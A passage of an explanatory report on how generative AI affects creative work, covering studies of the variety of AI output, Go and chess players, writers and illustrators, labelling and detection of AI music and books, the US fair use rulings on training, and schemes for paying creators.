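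The average difference between works is also a poor measure of how much choice people have. Suppose a bookshop has 1,000 stories with 500 plots between them. AI adds 9,000 more, of which 5,000 are the same treasure hunt and the other 4,000 add 500 new plots. Two stories picked at random now share a plot about a quarter of the time, up from almost never, but a reader willing to search can find twice as many plots.

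This helps explain why market studies are more encouraging than experiments. Goldberg and Lam found that AI increased the variety of stock images made and bought, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books gave readers somewhat more to choose from. Whether readers benefit depends on how well search and recommendations lead them past the 5,000 treasure-hunt stories.

### One model or many

If everyone asks the same model for ideas, they draw on one source. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested whether using several models would make ideas more varied. They compared students' and AI's ideas for new products that would appeal to students and cost less than $50. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, based on whether people said they would buy the product, but they were less varied. Newer models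 produced more varied ideas, and combining ideas from several companies' models brought variety almost to the human level. So did giving the model a randomly chosen personality or design constraint.

Combining models may help less in future if they grow more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same open-ended requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In one task, the models listed unusual uses for everyday objects. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. With a hundred requests typical of real users, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Longer answers could partly explain the larger drop, because the researchers compared whole lists of uses, and two long lists are more likely to overlap.

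These results are compatible with those of Terwiesch and colleagues, because a new model may produce work that is more varied than its predecessor's but also more similar to its rivals' work.

The best-known claim that AI models give similar answers was overstated. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found that the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this kind of similarity an "Artificial Hivemind." Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, but the rest used many other metaphors, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were also less varied than answers about most of the eleven other subjects they tried.

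Someone who asks any leading chatbot for a metaphor about time will probably get a river. People might well mention rivers often too, but Jiang and colleagues did not ask any people the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from models by changing the prompt, but better instructions don't help with everything. D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor making their word choices more random did much to increase the variety of whole stories. Dong and Yakura asked models to write metaphors as each of their real participants, giving details such as age, education and first language. The best model's metaphors still had only about three quarters of the variety of the metaphors people wrote unaided.

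### Go and chess players

Professional Go players changed how they played after machines became clearly better than they were. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After such programs appeared, players made better decisions and more often played moves not found in earlier records.

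The new moves also came earlier in the game, according to Scientific American. Before AlphaGo's victories, new moves were on average worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they were better. Some of the improvement may have come from players memorizing Go programs' sequences.

The review *AI and jobs* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. These players improved too, but their openings became more alike. This is consistent with the Go finding, because a whole generation can abandon old habits for the same new ones. The Go study compared moves with those of the past, while the chess study compared players with one another.

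Novelists can't expect the same help from AI as Go players, who can use a program to check whether a strange move wins more games. There is no such measure for a strange opening chapter, and a model trained on people's quick preferences may lead the novelist back to something easier to read.

Lee said that AlphaGo "made me question human creativity" and that he had to study Go more. He retired in 2019 and told the Yonhap news agency that AI was one reason, because even the top human player could no longer be the best. Other professionals kept playing and improving.

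### Writers who preferred the machine

The most detailed evidence about writers comes from those who competed with AI at imitating famous authors. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the 28 MFA writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's.

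Several writers were shaken. One, who had thought they could recognize AI writing, felt "pretty horrified". Another began to doubt their own grasp of language and resolved to work harder on their sentences. A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One realized they had been looking mainly for readability, and worried that they had chosen easy passages over more unusual ones.

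Some responded by changing their view of what writing is for. One distinguished writing for money from writing as a way of seeing or thinking, and said that using AI removes what the writer gets from the process. On that view, writing is still worthwhile when a machine does it better, just as running is when cars are faster. But this is little comfort to someone who mainly wanted to be good at something difficult and be recognized for it.

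The interviews probably exaggerate the loss of confidence, because the list included only pairs that AI had won. In the full experiment, when the AI had only a prompt to work from, the human passage won the experts' majority vote on quality in 82.7 percent of pairs. The researchers recorded how the writers felt soon after the news, but didn't measure whether they wrote less in the following months.

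In an interview with the University of Michigan, Dhillon suggests that writing programmes teach what is hardest to imitate, such as a distinctive voice and deliberate choices about the whole narrative. He gives the example of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, whose humour and sudden changes of tone were hard for the fine-tuned model to copy. But Tulathimutte had also published fewer books to train the model on, so his work may become easier to imitate as he publishes more.

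### Do people create less?

The best figures on whether people stop creating come from Pixiv, the Japanese drawing site. Kim, Jin and Lee's *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026) compared illustrators with comic artists there after an image generator for anime-style art came out in October 2022. The generator could make single pictures but was poor at keeping a character consistent from one panel to the next. By November, AI made up about 22 percent of new illustrations but only 4 percent of new comics.

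Illustrators on Pixiv who didn't use AI posted 10.1 percent fewer works than they otherwise would have. Those with links to commercial sites, such as paid subscription services, cut back more, by 14.3 percent. Money therefore seems to have been part of the reason, though people also post on Pixiv for attention, which fell too. The figures cover only posted work, so some illustrators may have carried on drawing without posting, for instance to stop AI companies from training on their work.

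Fewer than 0.5 percent of established creators switched to AI, so newcomers probably made many of the AI pictures. The site may have gained people who had never posted a drawing while its experienced illustrators posted less.

Chess is a more hopeful case. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion. Many of them joined because of the pandemic and a popular television series, not because of AI, but the machines' superiority clearly didn't put people off. However, a chess player needs only an opponent of similar strength, while most writers want readers, who can choose a machine's book instead.

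AI could also encourage people to create when they have never had the skill or time. A parent who can't draw can now illustrate a bedtime story. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the weaker writers improved most with AI ideas, which supports the claim that AI widens access to good results. Whether people enjoy those results as their own is less clear. Writers with AI ideas didn't rate their stories any higher than unaided writers did, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite earlier research in which writing with AI reduced people's sense of ownership. When Doshi and Hauser's raters learned that a writer had received AI ideas, they reduced the writer's claim to the story by at least a quarter, though most still considered writing it a creative act.

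### Shared works, trust and taste

If many readers turned to stories made for them alone, they would have fewer books in common to talk about. There is no direct data on this yet, and music listening is still concentrated on a tiny share of tracks. Stories could also become more alike even as people shared fewer of them. For example, a million people could each have a private copy of much the same treasure-map novel, with different names in it.

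The claim that AI will weaken ties between artists and audiences also rests mostly on opinion. One writer whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed had become more suspicious as a reader, and expected people to be less willing to pick up a book by an unknown author. If that happens, distrust will hurt new human novelists most, because readers already trust established ones. Another interviewee was more optimistic, because people like a name attached to creative work.

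There is better evidence that AI influences what people write. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites studies in which AI suggestions moved users towards opinions the model tended to generate, and culturally distinct writing towards styles better represented in the model. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, people whose first language wasn't English wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone. When AI suggested the metaphors, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

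*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) extends the concern to readers, predicting that they may meet the same narratives repeatedly if they all get information from similar models, though it does not measure this. Publishers, film studios and writing programmes have also long shaped taste, and one of the interviewed writers thought AI's homogenizing effect was no different from that of American MFA programmes. But AI may be adding to the repetition in genre fiction, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found that top-selling books with substantial AI text use more distinctive language from existing books than those with no AI text.

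One company can now change the style of writing that hundreds of millions of people see by updating a single model. If models tend toward consoling endings, as in the flash fiction about the drinking father, readers might come to expect them. Testing this would require following readers for years.

The strongest argument on the other side is that AI could serve people whom the market now serves badly. Suppose 400 people want detective novels in a regional language and would pay $5 each. Their $2,000 can't support an author for a year, but it could pay for an AI-generated novel and a week of an editor's time. Stock images offer some evidence for this, since AI increased output most in subjects that previously had few pictures. There is little evidence yet for books in small languages, and the novels might be imitations of standard English-language thrillers with local place names.

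The effect on culture may depend largely on who supplies the ideas. Dong and Yakura let non-native English speakers choose which language to use with the AI, and 84 of 228 chose their native language. The AI translated their metaphors into English. These metaphors appeared slightly more varied than those of people who used the AI in English, though the evidence is tentative.

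## What can labels, copyright and payment rules change?

A reader who would pay extra for a person's novel can do so only if she can tell which novels people wrote. Labels and certificates are meant to provide that information. Copyright law and payment schemes instead address how creators earn a living when they compete with machines that learned from their work. If machines learn to write better novels without copying anyone, most copyright claims disappear, and payments to artists have to be justified on other grounds.

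### Why honest sellers need proof

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Used-car sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons"), but buyers can't tell, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse that price and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and in the extreme case only lemons are left.

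The same can happen to novels. Suppose some readers would pay $12 for a novel they knew a person had written and $6 for one written by a machine. If half the novels on sale are machine-written and nobody can tell which, these readers offer $9. An author who needs $10 a copy stops selling. Only machine-written novels remain, and readers offer $6 for them. The author and a reader would both have gained from a sale at $11, but she couldn't prove she had written the novel herself. Any proof that cost less than $2 a copy would have made the sale possible.

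Customer reviews can warn people about a bad car, because buyers usually discover the defects within weeks. They are less help in identifying novels written by a machine, because readers may never find out. Organic food is a closer comparison, since shoppers can't taste how a farmer grew a carrot and rely on inspectors. But a label saying that a person wrote a novel would be harder to verify, because nobody can watch a novelist work for two years.

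Proof that a person made a work also can't make buyers pay more for it if they don't value human work more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market for computer games, buyers knew which games people had designed and paid no more for them.

### What listeners say they want

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for Deezer. It played them three tracks and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Wendel reports that 97 percent failed. Two of the tracks were AI rock and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

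Deezer seems to have reached its 97 percent figure by counting anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks as failing. People guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so about 88 percent of them would fail. Listeners did worse than that, which suggests that many made the same mistake, perhaps because the AI tracks sounded convincing or the 1970 recording sounded odd. With only three tracks, a different choice of songs could have given a very different figure.

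In the 2026 survey, 80 percent of people wanted labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music. Among streaming users, 74 percent thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks, but nearly 57 percent of the people who joined Deezer that October had at least one.

These two figures describe different groups. The 57 percent had just moved to Deezer from other services, and some may have chosen it because it labels AI music. If both figures applied to the same people, at least 31 percent of them would have AI tracks in their playlists without realising it.

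Many people who want labels are still willing to hear some AI music. Wendel reports that 41 percent of streaming users would like to filter out fully generated music, while 61 percent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. People also distinguish between uses of AI. Wendel found that 54 percent would find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, but 45 percent would accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

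A useful label would specify what the AI did, because a single "made with AI" label would hide the difference between work made with AI's help and work made by AI alone. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers marked down a story by a person using AI as much as one by AI alone. A singer who used software to clean up a recording might therefore be marked down as much as someone who typed one sentence into Suno.

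### Detectors, certificates and content credentials

Deezer says it can extend its detection software to almost any new generator if it has examples of that generator's output. Listeners then don't have to rely on uploaders to be honest. But Deezer describes the software as a tool for fully generated music, so it can't supply the labels people want on AI-assisted songs. AI text is harder to detect, since fine-tuned models already evade a leading detector.

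Even when labelling is incomplete, buyers can learn something from a missing label. Suppose a shop has 100 songs, half of them machine-made. If a detector labels 40 of the 50 machine-made songs and no human ones, 83 percent of the unlabelled songs are human. If it labels only 10, the share is 56 percent, and a listener who assumes an unlabelled song is human will often be wrong.

A certificate marks the human work instead. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark in 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and can then put the mark on the cover. If such marks were cheap and trustworthy, nearly all human authors would use them, and readers would assume that a machine wrote any book without one. Nobody would then need to force publishers to disclose which books were written by AI.

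But the mark depends on the author's word. Suppose it adds $5,000 to a novel's revenue and the organisation catches one false claim in 50. To deter a publisher who cares only about money, getting caught must cost more than $250,000. A famous novelist could lose that much, but a publisher with twenty pen names can drop the one that got caught. So although established authors need certificates least, their certificates are the most believable.

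Content credentials record how a file was made and edited. A camera or editing program attaches this record and adds a digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the file or the record. A news editor can then check that a photograph came from a particular camera and see any recorded edits. But a screenshot loses the record, and many genuine pictures never had one, so a missing credential proves little. The method is weaker for novels, because a record of every keystroke can show that a person typed the words but not whether she copied them from a chatbot.

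### The European rules

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026, with a few months' grace for some systems already on the market. Companies that supply AI generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect. People who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video) must disclose that they used it. If the work is obviously artistic or fictional, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. Publishers must disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

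The publisher of an AI-written romance novel doesn't have to put a label on the cover, because the book is neither a deepfake nor public-interest news. The company behind the model has to mark the text, but rewriting or retyping can remove the mark. The rules therefore help news readers more than novel readers, though people seem to care more about human authorship in novels.

### Fair use and three kinds of harm

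American law allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the person copied, and the effect on the original's market. Quoting a novel in a review is usually fair, because few people read the review instead of buying the novel. In 1985 the Supreme Court called the effect on the market "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use".

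AI companies copy whole books to train their models, though the models seldom reproduce much of any one book. Whether this copying is legal therefore depends largely on what counts as harm to the market. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California gave opposite answers to that question within two days.

In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, authors sued Anthropic. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, Judge William Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it put the authors' books to a very different use. He compared the model to an aspiring writer who reads and memorises many books. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave users copies of their work. Alsup accepted that training might lead to "an explosion of competing works", but thought that teaching schoolchildren to write well could do the same.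 In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching a child to write. He reasoned, in effect, that a child who learns to write grows up to produce a few books, whereas one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He considered three ways the training could harm the authors.

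The first alleged harm was that people might read the books through Llama instead of buying them. But even experts trying to extract text got no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. The second was that Meta had not paid for a licence. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee. If that loss counted as harm, he reasoned, the fourth fair use factor would always favour the owner.

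The third was dilution, in which large numbers of machine-written books take sales from the originals without copying any particular book. Chhabria thought this would often decide such cases in the authors' favour. He doubted it would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but wrote that AI books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". Earlier fair use cases had seldom depended on this kind of harm because a single book takes few sales from a similar one, but a model can generate millions of books.

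Meta still won, because its expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on the authors' sales, and the authors offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that he ruled against these authors because they had made the wrong arguments, and that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful.

### How far could the dilution theory go?

Chakrabarty and colleagues say their evidence of falling revenue per book bears directly on this question. It partly fills the gap in the case brought by the authors suing Meta, at least for self-published genre fiction. But finding AI text in a romance novel doesn't show that Llama wrote it, or that the novel took sales from those authors.

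Chhabria also set a harder test, which compares the current market with one where AI companies trained their models without copyrighted books, rather than one without AI. Suppose an author used to sell 10,000 copies, sells 6,000 now, and would sell 7,000 if the models had learned only from books whose copyright had expired. The copying caused 1,000 of her 4,000 lost sales. If models trained without copyrighted books would write just as well, the copying caused none of the lost sales.

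In 2025, Chhabria had evidence that training on books made models more creative and better at long texts, so he expected a model trained without copyrighted books to be much worse. The experiment with imitations of famous authors supports this view, because fine-tuning on an author's books greatly improved the model's results. But if later models improve mainly through practice and feedback, copyright will be able to address a smaller share of the harm.

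The theory also doesn't help writers who had published nothing when the company trained its model. The next Agatha Christie may be one of them. The company would have copied none of her books, so she couldn't sue, even though she is the sort of writer Chhabria most expected to suffer.

Meta and a group of law professors objected to the dilution theory, arguing that a model's output counts as harm only if it infringes copyright itself. Chhabria answered that an AI-written romance novel still replaces a human-written one when a reader buys it instead. In testimony to the US Senate, Lee (2025) disagreed with the theory and pointed out that Chhabria's remarks on it were not needed to decide the case, so they don't bind other judges. He advised Congress to let the higher courts work through the issue first.

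### The Anthropic settlement and later rulings

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, but he found that downloading millions of pirated books for a permanent library was not fair use. *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that Chhabria did not treat Meta's use of pirated books as decisive. The judges therefore disagreed about piracy as well as market harm.

In July 2026, another judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the Anthropic case, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

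The payment is for the piracy and doesn't set a price for training. Anthropic had also bought printed books in bulk, mostly used, and taken them apart to scan them. Alsup ruled that this was fair use. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can train on a novel for the price of a used paperback, and the author gets nothing because authors aren't paid when used copies are resold.

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training came in September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross had built a search tool for lawyers, and its contractor had written training questions using thousands of short case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The court held that this was not fair use, because Ross used the summaries for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and aimed to compete directly with it. Some law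 firms had switched to Ross's tool.

That ruling may not help novelists much. Ross's tool found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and the judges stated explicitly that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general-purpose chatbot also has many uses besides writing romances. But lawyers expected parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

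The largest test of whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked him to rule for them without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question and argues that training is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that companies already buy licences for training, so unpaid use harms a real market.

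That argument failed in California but may do better in New York. The appeals court there ruled in 1994 that lost licence fees counted as harm when a company photocopied journal articles, because a workable system for buying permission existed. By that reasoning, each licensing deal OpenAI signs with a publisher makes it harder to argue that no licensing market exists. As of early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

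Authors who win may get money but still face as much competition. Chhabria pointed out that a company whose fair use defence fails can often continue if it pays for a licence.

### Who owns a machine's novel?

American copyright protects only what a person created. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's prize-winning Midjourney picture because he would not exclude the parts the software had generated. A person who edits or arranges machine output can own that contribution, but not the rest. Britain's 1988 copyright act, by contrast, gave computer-generated works with no human author 50 years of protection.

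Copyright exists partly to let authors recover the cost of the first copy. An AI-generated novel that costs $100 to produce needs little protection. If it earns $500 before anyone copies it, the publisher makes a profit and will produce another. But even if AI makes all the footage for a film, someone who spends $2 million on editing and promotion could lose it all if rivals may sell the same film the next day. As de Rassenfosse and colleagues argue, AI may reduce the need to reward creation without reducing the need to reward development. Denying copyright should therefore discourage expensive AI productions much more than cheap novels.

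Denying copyright to machine-made work also gives people a reason to lie. A publisher who admits that a machine wrote a novel lets everyone copy it, while one who puts a person's name on it can claim full protection. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that a blanket ban on protection pushes people to conceal what the machine did. Copyright law therefore undermines labelling rules, and the label penalty adds to the temptation to lie. A short period of protection for openly declared machine work would encourage disclosure, though it would also make such work more profitable.

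Denying copyright to machine novels can hurt human authors, because free copying makes those novels cheaper. In the earlier example of two novels, the author took in $16,000 when the machine's novel cost $1. If free copies cut that price to nothing, the most she could take in would be about $12,000. She gains only if the lack of copyright keeps enough machine novels from appearing.

### Paying creators

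Governments and companies could pay creators in several ways, and only some of them depend on copying.

| Scheme | Problem it addresses | Who pays | If machines are better without copying anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | AI companies use work without paying | AI companies | Payments stop |
| Levy on AI firms | Separate deals with every creator cost too much | AI companies and their customers | Can continue if the law ties it to AI sales |
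| Changes to royalty pools | AI tracks take part of a shared pot | Mostly people who upload AI tracks | Can continue while subscribers stay |
| Public funding | The market doesn't pay for some work the public values | Taxpayers | Can continue if voters still value human work |
| Artists' basic income | Artists' earnings are low and irregular | Taxpayers | Can continue |

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But according to Chhabria's ruling, publishers often didn't hold the necessary rights. Individual authors did, and no organisation could license all their work together. If finding and signing up each of 500,000 authors cost $200, that alone would use up the $100 million. De Rassenfosse and colleagues worry that only the richest developers could afford such costs. An organisation that licensed many authors' work at once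 would make deals cheaper and give authors more bargaining power. But a company that could train an equally good model on old books and material it had commissioned wouldn't need those licences.

**Levies.** In 1965, West Germany began charging makers of recording equipment a levy because nobody could police copying at home, and collecting societies shared out the money. A levy on AI companies could work similarly and avoid millions of separate negotiations. CISAC forecasts that AI companies will earn about 9 billion euros from music and audiovisual work in 2028, so a 5 percent levy on that amount would raise 450 million. Wendel cites CISAC's estimate that music creators could lose as much as 4 billion euros that year. A wider levy could cover everyone who sells AI-generated music and video, a market that CISAC expects to be worth 64 billion euros in 2028. At 5 percent, it would raise 3.2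 billion, enough to replace much of the music creators' loss, though film-makers would want a share too.

But a levy raises little if competition makes machine work very cheap. In the two-novel example, the stronger machine's novel sold 6,000 copies at $1. A 5 percent levy would raise $300, while competition from the machine cut the human author's revenue by $48,000. Most of the gain went to readers, who got a better book for less, and a levy on sales can't tax that gain. Legislators would also have to decide how to divide the money. Paying by past sales would favour famous artists, while equal payments would encourage everyone with a published song to apply.

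**Royalty pools.** In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 69 percent of people thought fully AI-generated music should earn less than human music. In the earlier example, AI tracks had a fifth of the streams and human artists got $800,000 of a $1 million pot. If each AI stream counted as half a stream, human artists would get about $889,000. This rule would depend on detecting AI tracks, and it would give uploaders another reason to hide their use of AI.

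A streaming service could also divide each subscriber's payment among only the artists that subscriber plays, which doesn't require knowing whether a person or a machine made a song. Suppose two people each contribute $7 a month. One plays 600 songs by human singers, and the other plays 7,200 short machine-made tracks while asleep. If the service divides the $14 by streams, the singers get $1.08. If it divides each person's money separately, they get $7. This prevents heavy background listening from diverting other subscribers' money, but it doesn't help singers whose fans come to prefer machine-made songs.

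**Public funding.** Taxes can reach gains that levies miss, because readers who save money on novels still pay tax. Public money is especially useful where many people benefit but nobody wants to pay alone, as with the $5,000 investigation of a city's water supply. If a machine could do that investigation better, the city should fund the machine. A grant for a human novelist would then need a different justification, such as the value of having local people write about their own lives. Funding bodies, like readers, would need to know who wrote the book, and also who wrote the application.

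**Basic income.** In 2022 Ireland chose 2,000 artists by lottery and began paying each 325 euros a week, or about 34 million euros a year in total. The lottery allowed researchers to compare them with similar artists who were not chosen. Those who got the money spent more time on their art. The government has since decided to continue the scheme.

The payment doesn't depend on selling anything, so it would still support artists if audiences preferred machine work. It would not bring them an audience, and someone must decide who counts as an artist, which gets harder when anyone can generate an album in an afternoon. Limiting the payment to artists would also be harder to justify if AI displaced many other workers. A bookkeeper who had lost her job to software could fairly ask why a novelist got 325 euros a week and she didn't.
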